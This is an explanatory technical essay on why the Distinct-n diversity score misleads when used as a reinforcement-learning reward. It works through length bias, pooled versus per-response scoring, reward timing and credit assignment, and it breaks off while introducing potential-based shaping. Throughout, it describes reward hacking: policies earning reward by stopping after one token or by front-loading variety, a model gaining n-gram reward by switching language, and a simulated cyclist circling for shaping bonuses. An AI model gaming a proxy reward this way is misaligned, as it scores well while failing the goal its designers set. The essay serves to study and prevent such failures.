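# Why Distinct-n Misleads When Used as a Reinforcement-Learning Reward

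## What Distinct-n measures and what changes when it becomes a reward

Distinct-n measures how varied a text or list is by dividing the number of different word sequences in it by its length. Researchers mostly use it to compare finished text generators, such as chatbots. Some also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries different outputs and shifts towards those that score higher. Dividing by length is a weakness in a reward, because the program can raise its score by writing less instead of adding variety.

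### Computing the score

A *token* is one unit of a sequence: a word, a piece of a word or, in a playlist, a song. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, so a 1-gram (or unigram) is a single word and a 2-gram (or bigram) is a pair of neighbouring words. In those terms,

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of tokens or } n\text{-grams}}$$

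The sentence "the dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has nine words but only six different ones, because "the" occurs three times and "cat" twice. Its Distinct-1 is therefore 6/9, about 0.67. Its eight bigrams include "the cat" twice, so its Distinct-2 is 7/8. The shorter sentence "the dog ran" repeats no words or bigrams, so it scores 1 on both metrics.

| Text | Words | Different words | Distinct-1 | Bigrams | Different bigrams | Distinct-2 |
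| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the dog saw the cat and the cat ran | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| the dog ran | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| both sentences as one collection | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

The short sentence contains half as many different words as the long one, all of which also appear in the long one, yet it scores higher. The score correctly reflects how rarely a text repeats itself, but it is a poor guide to how much variety the text contains. People who speak of "diversity" usually mean some mixture of the two.

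Distinct-1 is a newer name for what linguists call the type-token ratio, the number of different words ("types") divided by the total number of words ("tokens"). *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) still uses the older name when measuring how varied the posts of simulated social-media users are. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces early uses to psycholinguistics, where researchers in the 1940s applied the ratio to the speech of children with communication disorders. That research had already found that a child's score falls as the child talks more, because every extra word adds to the total but only new words add to the number of different words.

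### Why the formula divides by length

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) gave Distinct-n its present name. Li and colleagues wanted to measure a particular failure of chatbots at the time, which answered almost anything with "I don't know". When they trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock replies (three of them starting with "I don't") made up 32% of its output, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

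To measure this, they counted the different unigrams and bigrams in all the generated replies and divided by the total number of generated words "to avoid favoring long sentences". Without the division, a wordy chatbot would have an advantage over a terse one, because a count of different words can only go up as a text gets longer. But the division creates a bias towards short text. Common words keep coming back, so the count of different words grows more slowly than the total, and the ratio falls with length even if the writer's habits stay the same. Liu and colleagues found this *length bias* (a change in the score with length when the property of interest stays the same) both in real subtitles and in artificial text with a fixed word distribution, and *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes it as a general feature of n-gram diversity scores.

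Researchers use different denominators for Distinct-2. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words, while *TalkMatrix* (2026), a paper on generating dialogue for fictional characters, divides by the number of bigrams, as the table above does. The two versions are identical for Distinct-1, but they differ noticeably for Distinct-2 on very short texts. "The dog ran" has two bigrams and three words, so it scores 1 when divided by bigrams and 0.67 when divided by words. A one-word reply has no bigrams, so it scores 0 when divided by words.

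Distinct-n depends heavily on which texts one pools before dividing the number of different n-grams by the total. "I don't know" has three different words, so its Distinct-1 is 1, the maximum. A thousand copies pooled together contain three different words out of 3,000, so the score falls to 0.001. Li and colleagues pooled a whole test set, which is why the dull chatbot scored low. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes this from pooling several replies to the same prompt, and notes that some researchers have used Distinct-n that way too. If each reply is scored separately, "I don't know" gets the maximum score, even though the metric was meant to detect such dull answers.

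### Policies, rewards and the option to stop

A system might build a playlist one song at a time, choosing at each step to add another song or stop. Its designer scores the playlist by Distinct-1 over artists, so two songs by the same artist count as a repeat.

The *policy* is the model in training. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from the current state to a probability distribution over actions. Here the state is the list of songs so far. Suppose that after three songs by three artists, the policy stops with probability 0.5, picks a fourth artist with probability 0.4 and returns to an earlier artist with probability 0.1. A text generator works the same way, but picks words instead of songs. It stops by producing an end-marker token, which training can make more or less likely, like any other token.

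The *reward* is the number that training is designed to maximize. A designer can give a *final reward* for the finished output, or a *per-step reward* after each action for the output so far. If the system plays artists A, B, C and then A again, the final reward is 3/4, and the per-step rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4. Designers who train language models on human preferences usually give a final reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the score for the whole response at the end marker.

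*Policy gradient* methods then make actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. In slightly simplified notation, the update that Lambert gives is

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; G \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $G$ measures how well things turned out. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the action becomes more likely. A positive $G$ moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. In practice $G$ is usually the reward minus some average, so that only better-than-usual results count in an action's favour. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that is popular for language models, takes the average over several responses to the same prompt.

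The playlist example shows what happens when Distinct-1 is the final reward. Suppose the list ends after the fourth song at the latest. Stopping at three songs scores 1, adding a new artist scores 1, and repeating an artist scores 0.75, so the average under the policy above is 0.975. Relative to that average, stopping and adding a new artist each get +0.025, and repeating gets −0.225. The system usefully learns to avoid repeats, but it gets as much credit for stopping as for finding a new artist. Stopping is also safer, because a system that continues will sometimes repeat an artist, so its average score after continuing is 0.95. Lambert explains that when a final score covers the whole response, methods like GRPO give every token the same credit, including the end marker.

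Designers often add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{score}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the price. In practice one estimates the divergence from the actions that the policy actually takes, by adding up the logarithm of the new probability over the old. If the starting model stopped after three songs 1% of the time and the policy now does so half the time, each such stop costs $\lambda \ln 50$, or about $3.9\lambda$. Say a full-length list typically scores 0.4, so that a perfect three-song list gains 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the early stop costs 0.39 and still pays. With $\lambda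 = 0.2$ it costs 0.78 and does not (ignoring the charges on other choices). The penalty is a price on drift, in other words, and whether it prevents a particular kind of drift depends on how much reward that drift brings in. As of 2026 it is the most popular safeguard of its kind in training on human preferences, according to Lambert, though many developers who train models for reasoning switch it off.

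### Ranking systems and training on the score

A length bias may matter little to a researcher who ranks a few finished systems. Liu and colleagues compared ten dialogue methods on a set of everyday conversations. Average reply lengths ran from 8.3 to 11.3 words, and Distinct-1 had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of diversity. The bias showed in two methods that tied on Distinct-1, although human judges rated the one with longer replies (9.9 words against 8.7) slightly more diverse. Still, these scores alone would have given a researcher a rough but usable picture. In the *TalkMatrix* test, each character has six dialogues on both sides of the comparison, which further limits how far length can distort the result, even if individual dialogues differ.

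Ranking systems by Distinct-n works because nobody built them to score well on it and their output lengths happen to be close. A policy trained on Distinct-n has no reason to stay between eight and eleven words. Over thousands or even millions of batches, it becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A one-word reply has a Distinct-1 of 1, so if the policy ever tries one and nothing else in the reward counts against it, the policy will be rewarded for it. A flaw that moved a system by a place or two in a ranking now gives the policy a way to earn reward, probably an easier one than widening its vocabulary.

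Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that has over-optimised a metric scores higher on new prompts as well as old ones, but "the metric itself was never quite right".

In the original chatbot experiments on Twitter conversations, the system with the best Distinct score was not the best system, even though none was trained to raise that score. An older system based on machine translation had a Distinct-1 of 0.098, against 0.051 for the best version of the method that Li and colleagues proposed, which used mutual information to choose replies. Human judges nevertheless preferred the new method's replies. This is a minor problem for a team comparing systems, because it can also look at the human ratings, but a learner that gets only the Distinct score would have no other information about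 quality.

Researchers have seen the same split with other metrics. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE matched human judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, weak but better than chance, and only about 50% of the time on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than when they selected them with a model of human preferences. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (2019), a question-writing model trained on two automatic scores improved on both, but human judges rated its questions significantly worse.

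A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property one wants, and *reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve that property, or that harm it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the result as high proxy returns with poor true outcomes. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model rewarded for n-gram variety on mathematics questions earned the reward partly by writing in a different language. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the proxy must correlate with the true goal on the behaviour of some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than under that policy. One of its examples is traffic, where average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people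 drive in the usual way.

Distinct-1 fits that definition well. If every playlist has 30 songs, the denominator is constant, and the score ranks lists exactly by their number of different artists. A starting policy that nearly always makes lists of about that length will show a strong correlation between score and variety. A designer can't use that correlation to judge how the score treats three-song lists, because the starting policy hardly ever makes any. But a learner that is free to choose when to stop can make three-song lists, and any such list with three different artists gets a perfect score.

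In *Automatic, Personalized, and Flexible Playlist Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Shih and Chi (2018) measured the variety of their playlists with Distinct-1 but chose not to use it as a reward, because dividing by length would favour every action that starts from a shorter list. They argued that a reward should depend only on the property the designer wants, which sometimes requires a different formula from the one used for evaluation.

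Designers still use the ratio as a reward. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (November 2026) rewards a model for the ratio of distinct words to total words. The reward also includes a term that grows with length up to 50 words, a bonus for sentence-ending punctuation and a deduction of 0.3 for answers under five words, so a very short answer loses some of the reward it would get from the ratio. No term depends on whether the medical explanation is correct.

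## Why the score falls as the output gets longer

Distinct-1 falls with length even if a machine draws every word at random from the same fixed list. The machine works the same way throughout, so the fall must come from the formula.

### Drawing words from a fixed list

Suppose the list has $V$ words and the machine draws $C$ tokens, with every word equally likely each time. A particular word has a chance of $1/V$ of coming up on any one draw, so its chance of never coming up in $C$ draws is $(1 - 1/V)^C$. Its chance of appearing at least once is 1 minus that. Adding up this chance over all $V$ words gives the expected number of different words:

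$$E = V\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^C\right]$$

Liu and colleagues derive the same formula and use it as the denominator of Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), their length-corrected version of the score. The expected value of ordinary Distinct-1 is $E/C$, which the table below gives for a list of 1,000 words. The last column is for a less even list of the same size, in which 100 common words account for half of all draws and the other 900 share the rest.

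| Tokens drawn | Different words expected (even list) | Distinct-1 (even list) | Distinct-1 (uneven list) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.96 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 0.952 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.632 | 0.483 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The score is the average over all draws, where a draw counts as 1 if it produced a new word and 0 if it produced a repeat. The first draw is always new. On the even list, the 101st draw has a probability of about 0.90 of being new, and the 1,001st about 0.37. Each draw is less likely to be new than the one before, so each one lowers the expected average. By 10,000 tokens the machine has used almost the whole list, and from then on doubling the length halves the score.

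When the output is much shorter than the list, the expected score is about $1 - (C-1)/2V$, because $C$ tokens contain $C(C-1)/2$ pairs and each pair matches with probability $1/V$. A 100-token output loses about 5% this way, and a 10-token output loses less than half a percent. The score depends on the output's length relative to the size of the list. With 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the machine could draw 1,000 tokens before its score fell to 0.952.

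The even list is the most favourable case. If some words are more common than others, more of the machine's draws repeat earlier words, and the expected number of different words falls. (With each word's own probability $p_j$ in place of $1/V$, the expected number is the sum of $1 - (1-p_j)^C$ over the list. For a given $V$ and $C$, this sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal.) In the table, the uneven list scores noticeably lower at 100 and 1,000 tokens, and catches up only when nearly all the words on both lists have appeared.

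### Heaps' law

Real language is much more uneven than that. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. There is also no fixed list to use up, because names, technical terms, new coinages and typing errors keep appearing. Linguists describe the result with Heaps' law, which relates the number of different words $D$ to the length $L$ of a text:

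$$D \approx K L^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $K$ and $\beta$ are constants that one fits to the text or collection in question. The review *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that Heaps' law follows from Zipf's law under some mild extra assumptions. Dividing both sides by $L$ shows what it implies for Distinct-1:

$$\frac{D}{L} \approx K L^{\beta - 1}$$

Since $\beta$ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the ratio keeps falling. If $\beta$ is 0.6, for example, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by about 0.76, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.40.

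Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, tested this on six collections of more than a billion words each, made up of English books, Spanish and Turkish web pages, and tweets in all three languages. At each length they averaged the results from 25 random fragments. They found $\beta$ between 0.53 and 0.61. When they fitted the decline of the ratio directly, its exponent was between −0.38 and −0.45, close to what Heaps' law predicts. At those rates, a tenfold increase in length reduces the ratio to between 35% and 42% of its original value.

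The languages differed much more in the level of the ratio than in how fast it fell. In 1.8 billion words of tweets, the ratio was 0.0074 for Turkish and 0.0016 for English, because Turkish builds many different word forms by adding endings. But the ratio fell with an exponent of −0.41 in both languages. So the ratio does reflect vocabulary, but length changes it by a similar proportion whatever the vocabulary is.

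These exponents probably don't apply to a chatbot's replies. The shortest fragments in the study had 2.5 million words, and the power law can't hold for very short texts. With $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it predicts a reasonable 1,000 different words in a text of 10,000 words, but an impossible 50 in a text of 25. According to the 2024 review, the law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, and in extremely long texts new words appear even more slowly than it predicts.

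### The type-token ratio in essays and speeches

Some of the clearest numbers for texts of a more ordinary length are about 80 years old. The early work Liu and colleagues cite is a 1944 monograph by John Chotlos on samples of written language. It was part of a University of Iowa research programme led by Wendell Johnson, who introduced the term "type-token ratio". In a companion study, *The Quantitative Differentiation of Samples of Written Language*, Mann asked 24 university freshmen and 24 patients with schizophrenia to write their life stories in at least 2,800 words, to test whether simple counts could distinguish the two groups' writing.

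Mann calculated the ratio both over all 2,800 words and as the average over 28 consecutive blocks of 100 words. The students scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on the blocks but only between 0.27 and 0.41 on the full text. The patients' scores fell just as sharply. The lowest-scoring patient had a higher ratio per 100 words (0.46) than the highest-scoring student had over a whole life story (0.41). Comparing a short sample from that patient with a long one from that student would make the patient's language seem more varied, although the student scored much higher at either length.

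The median student's ratio fell from about 0.72 to 0.33 as the length grew 28-fold. This decline, with an exponent of about −0.23, was gentler than in the billion-word collections but still large enough to obscure most differences between people. Mann concluded that samples must have the same number of words to be compared.

Researchers have continued to encounter the problem since. Liu and colleagues cite a 2004 book on children's language, by David Malvern and others, that criticised dividing by length. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, describes more than a century of work on how length affects measures of vocabulary. Bestgen also compared ten measures on samples of different sizes from the same essays by learners of English, and the plain type-token ratio was among the least consistent across sizes. The more complicated alternatives have had mixed success. Zechner (2023),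 in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, examined several existing measures on Swedish texts and found that they still depended on length.

Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give figures that help separate the effect of length from a real difference in vocabulary. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Donald Trump used 1,184 different words out of 8,064, a ratio of 0.147, while Joe Biden used 1,193 out of 6,729, a ratio of 0.177. They estimated that Trump would have used 1,062 different words if he had spoken only as much as Biden, which would have given him a ratio of 0.158. So a little over a third of the gap comes from Trump having talked for longer, and the rest seems to be a real difference.

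Labbé and colleagues also found a limit to the random-draw model. They predicted how many different words Trump had used by each point in the debate by drawing words at random from the transcript. Around the middle, the prediction was more than 10% too high. The same thing happened in every debate they examined, going back to 1960, because speakers stay on one topic for a while, repeating the words that go with it, and bring in other words (such as the names of countries) only when the topic changes. To get a better fit, Labbé and colleagues assumed that a specialised part of the vocabulary, 27% in Trump's case, arrives at a steady rate, while the rest arrives as it would in random draws.

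For Distinct-1, this means that a passage from a real text usually scores lower than an equally long random sample of words from the whole text. Shuffling the full text doesn't change its score, so the score falls less from the passage to the full text than random sampling predicts. It still falls, but one would have to measure the exact curve on the kind of text in question.

### One response or a whole test set

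Liu and colleagues measured the decline in film subtitles and artificial text. At each of a range of lengths, they took a set of 2,000 samples and calculated Distinct for the whole set. The score fell sharply in both kinds of text as the samples got longer. They also tested other dialogue collections, including Reddit and Twitter posts and chats about the Ubuntu operating system. There they averaged ten such sets at each length and found a roughly linear decline.

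Each kind of text makes up for a weakness in the other. People may talk about different things in long sentences than in short ones, so the decline in the subtitles could partly reflect a real change in how they use words. The artificial text rules that out, because its word probabilities are the same at every length. The probability of token number $k$ was

$$P(X = k) = \int_0^{v} \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{v\,k!}\, d\lambda$$

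with $v = 30{,}522$, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. This looks complicated, but it comes to almost exactly $1/v$ for every token except those within a few hundred of the end of the list. The artificial text was therefore very nearly the even draw described above. It confirms that the formula alone produces a decline, but the subtitles are the better evidence for language in which some words are far more common than others.

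The decline is sharp largely because the 2,000 samples are pooled. At ten tokens each, a set contains 20,000 tokens, and the even-draw formula gives an expected score of 0.73. At 20 tokens each, the set contains 40,000 tokens and the expected score is 0.56. Scored separately, the samples would average more than 0.999 at both lengths. $C$ in the formula is the total number of tokens scored together, so in a pooled set it grows with the number of responses as well as with their length.

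Most published Distinct-n scores are for whole test sets. Li and colleagues reported a Distinct-1 of 0.023 for a standard chatbot on about 2,100 Twitter conversations. A single reply could only score that low by repeating one word more than 40 times. An ordinary ten-word reply repeats perhaps one word or none, so it scores 0.9 or 1. Published scores of around 0.02 therefore can't serve as a benchmark for individual replies. They also can't be compared with scores from a much larger or smaller test set, because the same chatbot would score lower on twice as many conversations.

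Even when two methods produce the same number of replies, pooled scores can hide a difference in vocabulary. The two methods that tied in the comparison by Liu and colleagues both had a Distinct-1 of 0.0235. The test set had about 5,800 replies, so the method with shorter replies (8.7 words on average) produced about 1,180 different words out of 50,000, while the other (9.9 words on average) produced about 1,350 out of 58,000. If vocabulary grew with length to the power of 0.6, the first method would have produced only about 1,280 different words in 58,000. The second method therefore probably had the wider vocabulary, but its longer replies lowered its score to the same level.

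Liu and colleagues point out that developers can also make a model's outputs longer or shorter without further training, by adjusting a setting when it generates text. A developer could raise a model's Distinct score by shortening its outputs and appear to have made the model more diverse.

### Pairs and longer sequences

The score falls more slowly for larger $n$ because there are many more possible n-grams than words, so a text can reuse a word many times without repeating an n-gram. A list of 1,000 words allows a million different bigrams. A text of 10,000 words drawn uniformly at random from that list has an expected Distinct-1 of 0.100, as in the table, but an expected Distinct-2 of about 0.995.

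In real language the difference is smaller, because people use a few pairs like "of the" over and over. The standard chatbot that Li and colleagues tested on Twitter had a Distinct-2 of 0.107, almost five times its Distinct-1. On film dialogue its Distinct-2 was 0.0136, only about 2.4 times its Distinct-1 of 0.0056, probably in part because it relied so heavily on stock replies there. When a chatbot repeats a whole sentence, it repeats every pair and triple in it, so a larger $n$ gives much less protection against this kind of repetition. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues measured only single words, so their exponents don't show how fast Distinct-2 falls.

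Distinct-2 can also rise with length if one divides by the number of words, as Li and colleagues did. A text of $L$ words has only $L - 1$ bigrams, so even if it never repeats one, its score is

$$\frac{L-1}{L}$$

The highest possible score is 0.5 for two words, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. For a pooled test set, $L$ is roughly the average length of a reply. Average lengths of 8.3 and 11.3 words give highest possible scores of about 0.88 and 0.91, so this limit has a fairly small effect on comparisons of similar systems.

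The choice of denominator can matter more for single outputs, because dividing by the number of words makes the score rise with length before it falls. Suppose the share of repeated bigrams grows steadily with length and reaches 5% at 100 words. Distinct-2 is then about 0.90 at 10 words, peaks at about 0.96 around 45 words, and falls to 0.94 at 100. Dividing by the number of bigrams instead gives the shortest texts the highest scores, and any two-word output gets a perfect 1.

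## How the way the score is paid decides what is learned

A designer who chooses Distinct-1 as the reward must still decide when to give it. The policy can receive the score once, for the finished output, or after every token. The learning algorithm can then credit each token with only its own reward or also with all the rewards that follow. These choices can reverse what the policy learns. One arrangement makes a one-song playlist the best possible output, while another favours playlists that never end.

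Below, $t$ is the number of tokens so far and $D$ is the number of different tokens among them, so the current score is $D/t$.

### One payment for the finished output

Suppose the policy receives the score of the finished output and can stop whenever it likes. One more token changes the score to $(D+1)/(t+1)$ if the token is new and to $D/(t+1)$ if it is a repeat. If $p$ is the chance that it is new, the expected score is $(D+p)/(t+1)$, and this beats the present score only under a simple condition:

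$$\frac{D+p}{t+1} > \frac{D}{t} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{D}{t}$$

The score is an average, so another token raises the expected score only if its chance of being new exceeds the share of new tokens so far, just as an exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. After the first token the score is already 1, and no probability can exceed 1, so a one-token output gets the maximum score. A longer output can match it only by never repeating a token.

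The machine that picks each word with equal probability from a fixed list lowers its expected average with every draw, so under the rule it should stop, whatever the current length.

The rule covers only the next token, and a policy that has already repeated itself may score higher by planning further ahead. After two songs by the same artist, the score is 1/2. If each further song has an even chance of bringing a new artist, playing one more leaves the expected score at 1/2. But a policy that stops if the third song brings a new artist, and otherwise plays a fourth, averages about 0.52. Planning ahead can therefore help a policy recover from early repetition, but it gives no reason to write a long output in the first place.

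Cutting an output down to one token raises its score by $1 - D/t$, so more repetitive policies gain more from it. A policy that picks a new artist 95% of the time averages about 0.95 on 30-song lists and can gain only 0.05. A policy that typically fits 14 artists into 30 songs can gain 0.53. Unfortunately, the second policy is the one a designer would most like to improve. Replacing its 16 repeats with new artists would also raise the score by 0.53, but that requires learning many separate choices, whereas stopping early only requires one action to become more likely.

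### A payment after every token

If the policy instead receives $D/t$ after every token and training maximises the sum, the incentive reverses and favours longer outputs. Every output contains at least one distinct token, so the reward at step $t$ is at least $1/t$, and each additional token increases the sum.

A playlist of 30 songs by a single artist earns

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 3.99$$

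A list of three songs by three different artists gets a total reward of 3. Four songs by four artists get 4, barely more than the 30 repeats, and the single-artist list passes 5 by song 83. Its total grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, makes the sum finite but leaves every reward positive, so adding songs still raises the total.

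Averaging the rewards instead of adding them favors short lists again. Shih and Chi define their training objective as the average reward per time-step. If the policy could stop after one song, that list would have a perfect average of 1, the same score it gets with a single reward at the end.

Their policy can't choose when to stop, though. Each action picks a song, and every playlist it trains on has 30 songs. They still rejected Distinct-1 as a reward, so their objection must be about something other than stopping.

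### Lists of a fixed length

Shih and Chi objected that "all actions from states with fewer songs will be benefited". For example, if the second song in a list repeats the first artist, the score is 1/2, or 0.50. If a list has 13 artists in its first 29 songs and the last song adds a 14th, the score is 14/30, or about 0.47. This is a realistic figure, since the models that Shih and Chi trained scored between 0.39 and 0.49. If the learner credits each choice only with its own reward, the early repeat receives more than the late new artist.

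It is tempting to conclude that the policy will learn to repeat artists early in the list. On average it won't, because it never has to choose between a second song and a thirtieth. It chooses between candidates for the same place. As the second song, a new artist earns 1 and a repeat earns 0.50. As the thirtieth, after 13 artists, a new one earns 14/30 and a repeat 13/30. One can write the payment for any choice as

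$$\frac{D}{t+1} + \frac{[\text{new}]}{t+1}$$

where $[\text{new}]$ is 1 for a new artist and 0 for a repeat. The first part depends only on the state, meaning the list as it stood before the choice, so every candidate song earns it.

A payment that depends only on the state has no effect on the expected policy gradient. Call it $b(s)$. The policy gradient multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the gradient of the action's probability divided by that probability. Averaging over the policy's own choices multiplies by the probability again, which leaves

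$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in $\theta$ can raise them all, and pushing every action up equally has no net effect. This holds in each state separately, so it doesn't matter that early states have larger constants than late ones.

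The constant adds noise, sometimes a lot. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of picking a new artist, and the odds are currently even. At song 30, picking a new artist changes that number by +0.233 (times the learning rate). Picking a repeat changes it by −0.217, because a repeat also gets a positive reward and so becomes more likely. The average change is +0.0083. A typical single change is 27 times larger than that, so it would take an average over about 730 such choices to shrink the random error to the size of the effect.

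If the designer first subtracts 0.45, the midpoint of the two rewards, the noise in this example disappears. The reward for the new artist is then slightly above zero and the reward for the repeat slightly below, and either choice moves the number by exactly +0.0083. Designers subtract averages from rewards to reduce this kind of noise. To remove all of it, the average must account for how many songs and artists the list already has. A single average for the whole list would remove only part of it.

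Shih and Chi were right that choices made while the list is short receive larger rewards, but most of the difference is noise, not bias. Only the advantage of a new artist over a repeat affects the expected gradient. After $t$ songs, this advantage is $1/(t+1)$, so it shrinks from 1/2 at the second song to 1/30 at the last, although each new artist adds the same 1/30 to the score of the finished list.

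If variety is the only reward and new artists never run out, the way the score is given mostly affects the speed of learning. A new artist is still the better choice at every step, but the policy learns this much faster near the start. The difference matters more when variety competes with something else. Suppose another term in the reward, perhaps for how well the songs go together, adds 0.1 for each repeat. A new artist then earns more than a repeat up to song 9, the same at song 10, and less from song 11 onwards. The policy would learn to open with different artists and then repeat them for the remaining two-thirds of the list. If the reward were instead the final score plus the same 0.1 per repeat, choosing a new artist over a repeat would always lower the total.

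The cancellation also requires every available action to receive the constant, and a stop action doesn't receive it. The state-dependent part is therefore harmless in a 30-song list but largely determines the result when the policy chooses the length. Even subtracting a fixed number from every reward can change which policy is best. In the 30-song list, subtracting 0.5 from each reward lowers every total by 15 and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the policy can stop and training maximises the sum, the same subtraction means that each further song lowers the total once the score settles below 0.5.

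### Crediting each choice with later payments

Many policy-gradient methods credit an action with all the payments that follow it, because an early choice can affect everything afterwards. With Distinct-1 paid after every song, this makes the timing problem worse. A new artist at position $k$ raises $D$ by one in that payment and in all later ones. If the later songs add the same number of new artists either way, it is worth

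$$\sum_{j=k}^{30} \frac{1}{j}$$

more than a repeat. The table compares this with its worth under immediate credit and with its effect on the finished list's score.

| Position of the new artist | Own payment only | All later payments included | Effect on the final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song 2 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 0.03 |
| Song 10 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.03 |
| Song 20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Song 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

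A new artist at song 2 is worth 15 times as much as one at song 30 with immediate credit, and about 90 times as much with full credit. Discounting gives a ratio in between. If each later reward is weighted 0.9 times as heavily as the one before, the new artist at song 2 is worth about 1.72, which is 52 times the value of one at song 30.

Unlike the noise, this can lead the learner to prefer a much less varied list. For example, one playlist of 30 songs opens with three different artists and then only repeats them, so its final Distinct-1 is 0.10. Another 30-song playlist plays its first artist 16 times and then introduces a new one with each of the last 14 songs, so it has 15 artists and a final score of 0.50. The rewards add up to about 9.5 for the first list and 8.2 for the second. The less varied list gets a higher total because its few artists arrive early enough to count toward almost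 every reward.

A policy that can pick a new artist every time still does best that way, with the maximum reward of 30. But if the number of artists is limited, for example because they must fit a theme, the reward strongly favors using them all at the beginning.

### Paying only for the change in the score

A designer can avoid counting early artists repeatedly by rewarding the change in the score at each step. The reward for a token is the new score minus the old one, starting from zero. For artists A, B, C and then A again, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1/4. The rewards always add up to the final score, here 3/4, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once.

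Rewarding each change in the score removes the timing fault, provided that the learner credits each choice with all the changes that follow it. The total credit for a choice is then the final score minus the score before the choice. The score before the choice depends only on the state, so it cancels in the expected gradient. On average, the learner is therefore updated as if its only reward were the final score, in which a new artist counts for 1/30 wherever it appears.

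If the learner credits each choice only with the change it makes to the score, the timing fault comes back. A new token changes the score by $(1 - D/t)/(t+1)$ and a repeat changes it by $-(D/t)/(t+1)$. The difference is $1/(t+1)$, which shrinks as $t$ grows, just as it does when the policy receives the whole score after each token.

If the reward at each step is the change in score, the rewards still add up to the final score, so a policy that can stop still gets the maximum with a single song. The first song gets a reward of 1, the maximum total. After that, a new artist gets 0, a repeat gets less than 0, and stopping gets 0 without any risk. Only a fixed length removes this incentive to stop early.

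Another option is to give a reward of 1 for each new token and 0 for a repeat. The rewards add up to $D$, the number of different tokens, and each new artist counts equally wherever it appears. If the length is fixed at 30 tokens, this total is Distinct-1 multiplied by 30. If the length can vary, the reward favours long outputs, because another token raises the expected total whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the system produces a hundred repeats for every new artist.

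### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in the score has a well-known theoretical justification, which papers on language models sometimes use to support diversity rewards. It comes from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find.

Careless reward shaping can teach an agent to pursue the bonus instead of the goal. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching its destination. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. The rider can then gain 1 point per round trip by going back and forth forever, and has no reason to arrive. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm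 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays for the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

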